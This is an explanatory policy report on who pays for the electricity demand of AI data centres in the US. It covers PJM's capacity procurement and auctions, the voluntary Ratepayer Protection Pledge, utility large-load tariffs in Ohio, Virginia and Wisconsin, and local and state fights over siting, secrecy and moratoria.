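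PJM calls its version the backstop procurement. In *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM's board set the initial target at the 6,831 MW shortfall, less any new supply that data centres or utilities arranged themselves. PJM had already started a matching service to help data centres sign contracts directly with plant developers. The procurement was open only to new supply that would be ready by June 2032, including new agreements to cut demand.

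Each seller would get the price it had offered, for up to 15 years. The average of the accepted offers could not exceed $555 per MW-day, though a single plant could get more. Each plant would also sell its capacity in the ordinary auctions, and customers would pay or receive the difference between the contract price and the auction price. If a plant had a contract at $555 and the auction price was $325, customers would pay it another $230. If the auction price rose to $600, the plant would give back $45. The contracts would therefore give customers some protection against even higher prices, but customers would lose money on the contracts if prices fell.

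Moses Sutton of BNP Paribas, a bank, told clients that the $555 ceiling was probably too low to bring about new efficient gas plants, at about $3,000 per kilowatt. Fifteen years of payments at the ceiling would total about $3,040 per kilowatt, enough to repay the construction cost but not any interest. A plant would also earn money from selling energy, but PJM discounts capacity, so it would pay a 1,000 MW plant for less than 1,000 MW.

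#### Who would pay if the data centres never came

PJM proposed to divide the cost among its local areas according to how much their utilities expected demand to grow between 2026 and 2028. The shares would stay fixed for 15 years. Local utilities would assign the cost to particular customers, but if a state had no rules for charging data centres, PJM would spread it across all customers in the area, including households. So if a utility forecast 1,000 MW of data centres and none of them opened, its other customers could pay for the capacity until 2043.

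Plant developers would carry less risk. A developer whose plant was late would pay 20% of the contract price for the missing capacity, and PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay. Limiting developers' losses makes the contracts easier to finance, but local households could lose more from a cancelled data centre than a developer would from cancelling its plant.

The market monitor had objected to this arrangement in June, before the board's decision. In Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), it complained that PJM's plan left other customers with the "ultimate backstop risk" if either the data centre or the matching power plant failed to appear. It proposed to give each new data centre three choices:

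- sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant
- buy new capacity in a separate auction for data centres
- accept cuts when supply is short

Under this plan, PJM would take forecast data centres out of the ordinary auction. They would contract directly with power plants, and neither side could recover losses from other customers. The monitor accepted in an earlier report, summarised by the American Public Power Association, that the effect of data centres already in operation would remain. Bowring also told Utility Dive that hyperscalers could not keep their promise to protect other customers under PJM's present rules, because one price applies to everyone.

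Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that PJM's plan could cost the state's customers up to $562 million over the long term (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). PJM acknowledged that the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is a fair point, since only states can decide what a data centre pays its utility. But PJM did not have to buy capacity before anyone had agreed to pay for it. Its members had favoured a different plan, in which utilities, and perhaps data centres, would request a specific amount of capacity.

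Waiting for willing buyers is risky because there may be too few. Extra capacity makes the grid more reliable for everybody, so each utility has some reason to let others buy it. PJM's board gave more weight to closing the gap, while the monitor gave more weight to keeping the risk away from households. The monitor's plan deals better with the shortage of buyers than the members' plan, because a data centre that bought no capacity would be the one to lose power. However, in October FERC rejected PJM's own plan for compulsory cuts, which suggests that this part of the monitor's plan would also have met legal trouble.

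### From 6,831 MW to 630 MW

FERC approved only part of the plan in September, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the cost. Chairman Laura Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM had planned to accept offers from 30 September and announce the winners by early December, but postponed the procurement.

The Energy Department then made a rare filing at FERC. It wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled, so that PJM could "assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This would help with PJM's fixed shares, which could otherwise charge an area for 15 years based on one forecast. Tracking alone would not recover money from a developer that had gone out of business, so a utility also needs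 collateral or a signed contract before PJM buys the capacity.

PJM submitted a revised plan in the autumn that the consultancy ICF expects to reduce the risk to utilities. By then the amount needed had changed dramatically. Utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The difference in cost, if every contract averaged the $555 ceiling, would be large:

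| | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment per year | $1.4 billion | $128 million |
| Part above an ordinary price of $325, per year | $574 million | $53 million |
| Full payment over 15 years | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

If PJM had kept to its original timetable, it could have signed contracts for more than 6 GW of capacity that its utilities no longer expected to need in 2028. This is a strong argument for requiring data centres to commit money before forecasts include their demand. The capacity might not have stayed idle for long, since PJM has said that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, but that forecast is also uncertain and covers a much longer period.

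The lower forecasts do not reduce what customers will pay for the July auction, because PJM has already set the price for 2028/29. Even with the new forecasts, the price would probably have reached the cap, because PJM would still have been about 630 MW short. Near the reliability target, a fairly small shortage costs customers almost as much as a large one.

### Running data centres' own generators in an emergency

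PJM's procurement is unlikely to help in June 2027, when the first year of shortage begins. The quickest source of extra power by then may be the diesel generators that data centres already own. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order generators to run in an emergency, even if they would exceed the limits in their air permits. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued orders that let PJM and ERCOT call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites as a last resort.

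Wright's department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of backup generation that the grid was not using. That is five times PJM's shortfall, though much of it lies outside PJM. During the grid disturbance of July 2026, data centres in PJM switched nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own supply, which gives a rough idea of what they could do. The switch endangered the grid because it was unplanned, but the same switch at a time chosen by the operator would cover more than half of the shortfall.

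Emergency orders are still a poor substitute for power plants. They last at most 90 days unless the secretary renews them, and a site can run its generators only as long as it has fuel. Diesel engines also emit a lot of nitrogen oxides and soot, often close to homes, so neighbours would be exposed to more pollution to keep power on elsewhere. Texas law imposes a similar duty on large new users, but PJM would have to rely on voluntary agreements or another federal order.

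### The dispute over the December auction

PJM is due to open its next capacity auction on 9 December 2026, for the year from June 2029. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to wait until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars and make the grid less reliable. Although the auction is meant to secure supply, data centres that can count on it have less reason to bring new power plants with them.

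PJM kept to its auction date. *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026) reports that the advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the request to FERC on 27 November, arguing that PJM's rules wrongly make it buy capacity for AI data centres that may never exist. The price in this auction must be between $181.91 and $337.83 per MW-day. If PJM buys about as much capacity as it did in July, the difference between the two limits is worth $7.9 billion. A better forecast could save roughly that much at most through the price, and only if the price fell to the lower limit.

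PJM and its board replied that the cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). A delay would also shorten the time between the auction and the delivery year again, just as PJM is trying to return to its normal schedule. It would give investors another reason to doubt that the rules will last.

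The advocates seem to have the better case on the forecast, given how far utilities have just cut their own figures. The cap keeps the price from rising above $337.83, but customers could still pay that much because of campuses that are never built. PJM can also correct a forecast that is too low more easily than one that is too high, because it can buy more capacity in smaller auctions closer to the delivery year but cannot reopen the main auction's price. However, those later auctions can only buy from plants that exist or are nearly finished, so the advocates' approach depends on data centres paying for new plants in the meantime.

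## The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the contracts that could enforce it

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised at the White House to pay the full cost of powering their data centres, so that other customers would not have to. Their promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, is voluntary. It has no audits, no penalties and no method for deciding whether a company has paid enough, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Trump made the pledge national policy in a proclamation the same day, but the White House text assigns no agency to enforce it.

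### The five promises

The companies agreed to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres, and the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists five ways they will do it.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | How a breach would show | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply | State utility commissions, through the contracts they approve | The company's demand grows faster than the output of the new plants it pays for | Type, location and opening date of the plants |
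| Pay for network upgrades | State commissions for local lines, FERC for interstate transmission | A utility charges all its customers for a line that serves one data centre | Who pays for a line that also serves others |
| Negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not it uses the power | State commissions | A data centre opens on an ordinary industrial rate, or its bill falls with its use | Length of the commitment, size of the minimum payment, collateral |
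| Invest in local jobs and training | Cities and counties, if they write it into an agreement | Hiring falls short of the agreed number | Any number of jobs or dollars |
| Offer backup generation when power is scarce | Grid operators through connection terms, or the energy secretary in an emergency | Generators stand idle after an operator asks for them | Megawatts, hours and payment |

The promise of new power supply is the most expensive and the vaguest of these. The law firm McDermott points out in *White House's "BYOG" policy creates opportunities* that a company could apparently meet it with a virtual power purchase agreement. Under such a contract, the company pays the owner of a distant plant a fixed price but takes its own electricity from the local grid. A company could contract with a solar farm in Texas and count it towards a data centre in Virginia, which would not ease the shortage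 in PJM. A breach would also be hard to detect, because companies seldom publish how much power each site uses.

Some companies may want to buy new supply but be unable to, because many states require businesses to buy electricity from the local utility. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* calls for more states to let business customers choose their supplier. xAI made a more specific commitment than the pledge requires. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, promised 1.2 GW of generation as the main power source for xAI's supercomputer, according to TechInformed. Mississippi approved a gas plant of that size in Southaven six days later.

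The companies agreed only to "voluntarily negotiate" rates, so a company can keep that promise and still argue for a low minimum payment. The pledge also doesn't cover the rise in market prices that a data centre causes by using power, for example in PJM's capacity auction.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has not signed the pledge, published its own commitment in February 2026. The company promised to pay for grid upgrades and new supply, and to cover price rises caused by its demand until that supply is running. POWER Magazine called this the most detailed commitment from any AI developer. Like the pledge, it is voluntary, and Anthropic was still working out how to apply it where it rents computing from other companies.

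### More signatures, but no regulators

On 23 July Trump added 23 governors and many more companies to the pledge, bringing the total to at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data-centre developers. He told the signatories that household bills "will actually come down", but Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, thought it unclear whether consumers would save anything. The White House now lists more than 300 organisations, including Dominion, AEP Ohio, Crusoe and SB Energy. Brookfield, which plans to develop the Paducah data centre, is not on the list, but NextEra and Paducah's two local power suppliers are.

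The governors, all Republicans, signed a White House text promising to carry out the pledge "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions. The governors of Virginia, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not sign. The White House overstates its support when it tells critics who doubted the pledge could be enforced, on its website, that it has commitments from everyone who sets power prices. No state utility commission has signed. Governors appoint the commissioners in many states, but a commission must decide each case on the evidence and under state law.

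Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that states will have to turn the pledge into rules. They are right about the law, since retail electricity prices are mostly a state matter, and they found that only some states had adopted parts of the pledge. The Brookings Institution, which published their article, receives donations from four of the first seven signatories. In June, Representatives Kathy Castor and Gabe Evans introduced a bill to write the pledge into federal law, and Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reported progress in Congress in the week the governors signed.

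Under an order that Governor Josh Shapiro issued in August, Pennsylvania gives data centre developers a faster environmental review if they sign a legally binding agreement to follow the state's standards, Utility Dive reported. The standards include paying all the costs that the data centre causes and using new power supply from the same part of PJM. A developer that doesn't sign must get its local permits before the state will consider its application.

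### AEP Ohio's tariff

The usual way to bind a data centre is a large-load tariff approved by a state commission. Unlike a pledge, a tariff creates a debt that the utility can collect. POWER Magazine cites a database that listed 66 such tariffs and service rules in 34 states in November 2025, 36 of them already approved. Most of the work on these rules therefore began before the pledge.

AEP Ohio's tariff took effect on 23 July 2025. It applies to new data centres of at least 25 MW and to expansions of that size, on terms that the utility sets out in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*:

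- **Minimum payment:** the customer pays for a share of the capacity it has reserved, rising from 60% at 25 MW to 85% at about 117 MW and above. If 85% of its highest monthly demand in the past 11 months is more, it pays for that instead.
- **Length:** the contract runs for a build-up period of up to four years and then another eight.
- **Collateral:** the customer provides a guarantee or collateral worth half of all its minimum charges, unless it has a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount.
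- **Exit fee:** five years after the build-up period, the customer can leave by paying three more years of minimum charges.

A customer that leaves at the first opportunity has exactly three years of its contract left, so with the exit fee it pays as much as if it had stayed. A customer that cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, must repay AEP Ohio's full construction costs.

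Ohio's consumer advocate, the staff of the state's utility commission (PUCO) and Walmart supported these terms. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had backed a rival settlement in October 2024 (PUCO, 2025). That was 17 months before the pledge, so it wasn't a breach, but it suggests how hard companies may bargain when they "negotiate" a rate.

#### A customer that reserves 500 MW and uses 200 MW

Suppose a utility builds lines and substations for a data centre that has reserved 500 MW. Recovering the cost takes $60 million a year, or $120,000 for each reserved megawatt. The build-up period is over, but the data centre uses only 200 MW. The amount that the customer leaves unpaid is

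shortfall = yearly cost − (megawatts charged × price per megawatt)

| Terms | Megawatts charged | Customer pays per year | Shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 200 | $24 million | $36 million |
| 65% minimum | 325 | $39 million | $21 million |
| 85% minimum | 425 | $51 million | $9 million |

The utility's shareholders cover the shortfall until the commission next resets prices, after which other customers usually pay it. The 85% minimum removes three quarters of the shortfall, and a data centre that used nothing would still owe $51 million. AEP Ohio's previous tariff had a 65% minimum, according to the law firm Vorys, so the increase to 85% would save other customers $12 million a year in this case.

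Collateral matters when the customer can't pay. With a four-year build-up at the lowest levels AEP Ohio allows, the minimum charges over 12 years would total about $553 million, and the customer would have to provide about $277 million in collateral. If the customer failed as the build-up ended, it would still owe $408 million, and the collateral would cover about two thirds of that. A company with no investment-grade rating, such as OpenAI, would have to provide the collateral or find a richer guarantor, while Amazon or Microsoft could probably sign without either.

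This minimum covers the wires but not the power plants, because large customers in Ohio buy their electricity on a competitive market. In Virginia, where Dominion owns power plants, customers of 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution and 60% of their contracted generation, for at least 14 years. On those terms, the same data centre, using 200 MW of its contracted 500 MW, would pay for 300 MW of generation, leaving 200 MW that no customer pays for.

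A minimum payment can also enrich the utility. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. The association's expert had testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers. The association has its own interest, since its members are large power users and its energy group had backed the rival settlement. Still, unless the commission counts the minimum payments when it next sets prices, they will protect AEP's profits more than customers' bills.

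### From 30 GW of requests to 5.6 GW of contracts

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because it had requests for more than 30 GW. Its customers' combined peak demand had been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. When it reopened the queue and asked applicants to pay up to $100,000 for a study, about 13 GW of requests remained. By February 2026 developers had signed contracts for 5.642 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

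The step between the study and the contract matters most for forecasts. In September 2025, AEP multiplied the 13 GW of study requests by the 85% minimum and reported 11.1 GW to PJM, with the load starting in 2031 (AEP, 2025). Five months later, developers had signed for about half of that. A 12-year contract with collateral is much better evidence that a project is real than a study fee, which is evidently too small to show it.

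AEP Ohio describes the missing projects as speculative. Many probably were, but some developers may have gone to another state or decided to build their own gas plants. Critics say the utility's original demand figures were too high, and the dispute has gone to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

The tariff also leaves out most of the data centres that AEP Ohio has agreed to serve, because it exempts customers that were already connected or under contract. The utility's data centre contracts total nearly 18 GW, of which about 12 GW appear to be on older terms. A pending rate case could change this exemption.

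### How costs still reach other customers

A year before the pledge, Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argued in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that households were already subsidising data centres. They described utilities competing for technology companies by offering discounts, then recovering the money from customers who cannot leave. They examined 40 regulatory cases, according to E&E News' *Utility customers already subsidizing data center boom*. They found costs moving to other customers through special contracts, gaps between federal and state regulation, and co-location.

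A utility can negotiate a special price with one customer and ask the commission to approve it while keeping the terms secret. If the price is below the cost of service, the utility may try to recover the difference from other customers in its next general price increase. Those customers can't easily object because they can't see the contract. A published tariff avoids much of this problem because its terms are public and apply to every similar customer.

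Everyone in a utility's zone may share the cost of a transmission line built for a single data centre. In Virginia, commission staff testified that 25 of the 59 lines Dominion had built since 2021 were directly related to specific data centres. Those 25 cost about $2.8 billion, according to E&E News' *Virginia mulls shifting major grid costs to data centers*. *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Andrew Major, a lawyer for the commission, called the result a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favour of new large customers.

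In July 2026 the commission told Dominion to start charging data centres for equipment that serves them directly, such as their own substations. E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* reported that the commission also left open the possibility of charging them later for regional lines, which are much harder to trace to one customer.

Power plants and lines can outlast the contracts with data centres. AEP Ohio's contracts last at most 12 years, while a utility may spread the cost of a line over 40 years. On a $1 billion investment, $700 million would still be in the rate base when such a contract ended. That may be harmless if the grid is full and another customer wants the capacity, but it would be expensive if several data centres closed in the same few years.

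Utilities reply that other factors explain most bills. Their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, commissioned a study by Charles River Associates, which found that average household rates had roughly kept pace with inflation over five years. The firm attributed the largest increases in California to wildfire costs and those in the Northeast to volatile wholesale markets. But it agreed with critics that data-centre forecasts had driven up capacity prices in PJM, and that the market's design prevents PJM from charging the extra cost to data centres alone.

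The hyperscalers reply that they already sign contracts like AEP Ohio's and that their payments can lower other people's bills. Amazon points to an agreement in Indiana that should save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years, and Meta claims savings of $650 million in Louisiana, also over 15 years. Such savings are possible where the grid has spare capacity, but these figures are forecasts that depend on the data centres staying open and on what the utility would otherwise have built.

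### Microsoft's dispute in Wisconsin

Microsoft is building a large data-centre campus in Mount Pleasant, in southeastern Wisconsin. In 2025 it supported a proposal by We Energies, the local utility, to charge very large customers separate rates. A Microsoft executive said at the time that the rates would protect other customers, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In January 2026 the company presented the plan as a model for other states.

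The state commission found that the plan did not protect other customers well enough. On 24 April it extended the minimum contract to 15 years and lowered the tariff's threshold from 500 MW to 100 MW, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026). It also removed an option that would have let a data centre pay only 75% of the cost of some power plants, which could have left other customers paying $250 million for a $1 billion plant. Microsoft was publicly supporting a proposal with this option when it signed the pledge to pay the "full cost" of its power.

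Microsoft signed a 15-year contract under the revised tariff on 16 July. It still contained a clause the commission had struck out, which required power plants for data centres to be in eastern Wisconsin or Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Microsoft had asked the commission to reopen the case, partly to correct this, but the commission refused. We Energies says it will follow the commission's rules rather than the clause (Kiefer, 2026, *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision struck down*).

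Microsoft has also signed up for electricity from a planned gas plant that We Energies wants to buy for $1.8 billion. If the utility spread that cost evenly over 30 years, $900 million would be left to recover when Microsoft's contract expired. Other customers could have to cover it unless Microsoft renewed or the plant earned enough in the wholesale market.

The argument over transmission is more difficult because the state commission cannot make the transmission company bill Microsoft directly. American Transmission Company (ATC) expects to spend more than $500 million on the campus's connection. In summer 2026 it asked FERC to approve a minimum charge based on the capacity We Energies had requested for Microsoft. We Energies would pay ATC and pass the charge on. The charge would start when the lines were ready, even if the computers were not, and continue for 15 years after the last of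 them opened, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026).

This sounds like what Microsoft promised in the pledge, yet Microsoft protested to FERC on 21 August. It said that ATC and its affiliate We Energies had written the agreements without consulting it. Microsoft objected to a termination fee that could exceed the remaining value of the lines, and complained that it would have no clear way to challenge ATC's spending. It also argued that We Energies' other customers could still have to pay, and cited its signature on the pledge as evidence that it wanted to cover its own costs.

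The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Wisconsin customers, protested on the same day for a different reason. ATC would calculate the minimum from its standard rate, which reflects the average cost of its whole network. A campus that needs unusually expensive new lines would then pay less than those lines cost. The board still considered the plan "an improvement over the status quo", according to Wisconsin Watch. The state commission took a similar view.

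Microsoft's position is consistent with the pledge, but a smaller termination fee would also benefit Microsoft financially. It would benefit other customers only if the original fee was larger than the cost Microsoft would leave behind. We Energies' parent company has also signed the pledge, so both sides have promised to protect customers but disagree about what that requires. The pledge cannot settle that disagreement, and FERC has to decide whether the charges are just and reasonable. Microsoft asked FERC to send the parties to a settlement judge first.

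### Whether the companies have kept their promises

Nobody has systematically checked whether the signatories are keeping the pledge, and the savings that the White House advertises are weak evidence that they are. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* reports that the White House took credit for several deals that utilities and hyperscalers had made before the pledge. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University told the publication that he often sees utilities announce savings from data centres and then apply for large price increases. He added that the cost of serving data centres is hard to separate from the cost of serving other customers, so a price increase alone does not prove a breach.

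Virginia may provide a clearer case. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *The Virginia State Corporation Commission takes important first step* reports that Dominion and the data-centre industry objected to making data centres pay for lines that serve only them. The council campaigned for the change, but its account is specific, and the objection is hard to reconcile with the promise to pay for network upgrades. *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September Microsoft was keeping open the option of appealing against the commission's order, with a deadline in November. Microsoft could be contesting the method rather than the principle, as it did in Wisconsin. Appealing against paying for its own substations at all would breach the pledge.

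The promise to pay for unused power has not been tested much so far. The minimum payment matters only when a company needs much less electricity than it reserved, and most AI companies are still trying to get more.

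## County votes, state moratoria and tax exemptions

A technology company that has signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and found a power supply still needs local government approval to build. Trump's permitting orders did not change this requirement on private land, and they left states free to withhold their own permits and decide whether to tax the computers. In 2025 and 2026, counties, cities and states used these powers against some very large projects, though not always with the result opponents wanted.

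### The Digital Gateway in Virginia

The developers QTS and Compass Datacenters planned 22 million square feet of data centres in Prince William County, about 30 miles west of Washington (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026). The 2,100-acre site was next to Manassas National Battlefield Park (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). The idea came from local landowners who wanted to sell. Other residents objected to huge buildings beside a Civil War battlefield, the loss of open land, new substations and power lines, and construction traffic. QTS promised tens of billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs, and supporters hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue.

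The county had to make two decisions. In November 2022, its board of supervisors amended the comprehensive plan, which sets out how the county wants land used in the long run but does not permit anyone to build. In December 2023, after a public hearing of about 27 hours, the board voted four to three, with one abstention, to approve the rezoning, which changes what an owner may build.

A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and several residents sued. A circuit court judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026. *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that the county had broken the public notice rules in state law and its own ordinance. Virginia courts treat proper notice as a condition of a board's power to rezone, so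 the mistake was not repaired by good attendance at the hearing, where people spoke for 27 hours.

The courts left the plan amendment in place and never decided whether data centres belong beside a battlefield, so the developers could have applied again and the county could have advertised the hearing correctly. But by then the board no longer wanted the project. The board and Compass dropped their appeals in April, and QTS gave up on 2 July 2026. Five days later the board unanimously refused to amend its plan for a separate data-centre project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September it voted, again unanimously, to end automatic approvals for data centres, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. The notice defect stopped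 the rezoning, and local politics had time to turn against a second attempt during the two and a half years of litigation.

### Project Blue in Tucson

Tucson's refusal was quicker but achieved less. The developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data-centre campus, Project Blue, on 290 acres of county land southeast of the city. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted three to two to rezone the land and sell it to Beale. Beale then asked Tucson to annex the site so that the city's water utility could serve it. The company offered to invest $3.6 billion, create about 180 permanent jobs and build a pipeline, costing around $100 million, so that the campus could use treated wastewater instead of drinking water.

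Residents objected mainly to the amount of water the campus would use, which the city estimated at about 1,900 acre-feet a year. The city is in a desert and depends partly on the shrinking Colorado River. Residents also worried about electricity bills and disliked the secrecy around the project. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously not to proceed with the annexation.

Beale could still proceed after the refusal because the county had already approved the sale and the rezoning. The company switched to a design that needs far less water, and in December 2025 the state's utility regulator approved an agreement for Tucson Electric Power to supply up to 286 MW. Crews have now cleared the land and drilled wells, and Beale says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The company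 that owns the wells has permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year (about 31 million gallons), roughly a twentieth of what the city expected the original design to use.

The council therefore did gain something on water, the issue that had worried residents most. But saving water probably takes extra electricity, as it does in Abilene, and so adds to demand on the grid. Tucson also lost the chance to write conditions into an annexation agreement and to tax the campus as part of the city. The county's land sale settled where the data centre would stand, and it passed by one vote before most residents knew much about the project.

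Some people are still trying to obstruct Project Blue. In July 2026 a local recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). Developers have also proposed other data centres in the region. The largest is SpaceX's $50 billion campus near Willcox, in rural Cochise County, which is due for a hearing on 9 December 2026 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

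### Confidentiality agreements

When the Pima County supervisors voted to sell the land, the public did not know who would use the data centre. County officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A month after the vote, the news site Arizona Luminaria found a county document that named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as the intended user.

A developer usually asks for such an agreement when it first approaches a county's economic development staff. The officials promise not to reveal the company's name and often its plans for the site, power and water. Developers want secrecy because landowners raise their prices if they learn that the buyer is a company such as Amazon, and competitors can work out where the company plans to expand. State public-records laws still apply, but they often exempt trade secrets, and residents cannot easily request documents about an unannounced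 project.

The secrecy does harm because it lasts so long. Staff may spend months negotiating the water supply and tax breaks, and residents may first see the terms a few weeks before the vote, when officials have already put a lot of work into the deal. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined had signed nondisclosure agreements.

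After Project Blue, Pima County limited how long new agreements could keep a project secret. Its lawyers reportedly concluded that the county could not change agreements it had already signed, so those stayed secret (Ferguson, 2026, *Another secret data center*). One of them covered a previously unreported data centre on 160 acres west of the town of Sahuarita. Records requested by the *Tucson Agenda* showed that county staff had been evaluating the project for months (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*). A time limit helps only if it expires before the county votes on the project. A stricter rule would forbid a county to vote until it has published the name of the data centre's user and the expected use of power and water.

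Even without an NDA, the public often cannot get these figures. In Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, calls data and transparency "the hardest part" of regulating data centres.

### New York's moratorium bill and the governor's order

A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually meant to give officials time to write rules. Many counties and towns have adopted them for data centres, but states have found it harder to do so. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Mills objected that the bill did not exempt a project "that enjoys strong local support from its host community and region" (Tom's Hardware, *New York enacts one-year data center ban*). A state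 can thus override a town's wishes by banning a data centre the town wants or approving one it opposes.

New York's moratorium bill has advanced further than any other still pending. The Responsible Data Center Development Act passed the Senate by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39 on 4 June 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, cited rising utility bills, water use and disruption in places such as Virginia and Georgia, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. At the end of 2025, 48 large users were asking the state's grid operator for about 12 GW of power, up from six asking for about 1 GW in 2022.

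On 14 July, before the bill reached her desk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which created the country's first statewide moratorium. She said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", a depleted water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her order is weaker than the bill. In this table, the bill's terms come from a law firm's summary, Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and the order's come mainly from SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) and Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

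| Subject | The bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| What stops | New state environmental permits, unless construction has begun | Discretionary environmental permits, unless the application was already complete |
| Duration | One year from the governor's signature | Up to one year from 14 July 2026 |
| Study | Statewide environmental report within 18 months | Generic environmental impact statement |
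| Electricity | A third from renewable sources by 2030 and 90% by 2040, for sites of 5 MW or more | No renewable quota |
| Host communities | Public hearing three months before approval; developer funds local benefits | State agencies are to write rules |
| Construction | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American steel | No such terms |

Both measures work through the state environmental department's permits and do not ban construction outright. The bill would require developers to tell residents about a project's energy use, water use and requested subsidies at least 30 days before the hearing. This would prevent much of the secrecy seen in Arizona.

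The bill's moratorium would end six months before the environmental report is due, so the department could have to resume issuing permits without the study that the pause was meant to allow.

Business groups and building unions opposed the bill. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called its mandates "expansive and unworkable", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe-trades union, objected only to the freeze, because his members had spent years training for this work. The bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would benefit them once building resumed.

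Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that by early December the bill had still not reached Hochul and supporters were rallying for her signature. Once the legislature delivers it, she has ten days to sign it, propose amendments or veto it, according to Barclay Damon's *New York Establishes First-in-the-Nation Statewide Moratorium on Data Center Permits*. If she signed it unamended at the end of December, the pause would last until the end of 2027, about five months longer than under her order. The wait has already weakened the bill, because the bill exempts any data centre that starts construction before she signs. Projects between 20 and 50 MW, which the order does not cover, have had six extra months to start construction.

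Hochul's order stopped $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At Abilene's cost of about $26 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than 0.4 GW, a small part of the 12 GW in the queue. Most of the requests in the queue were probably far from needing a permit, and many may never have led to one.

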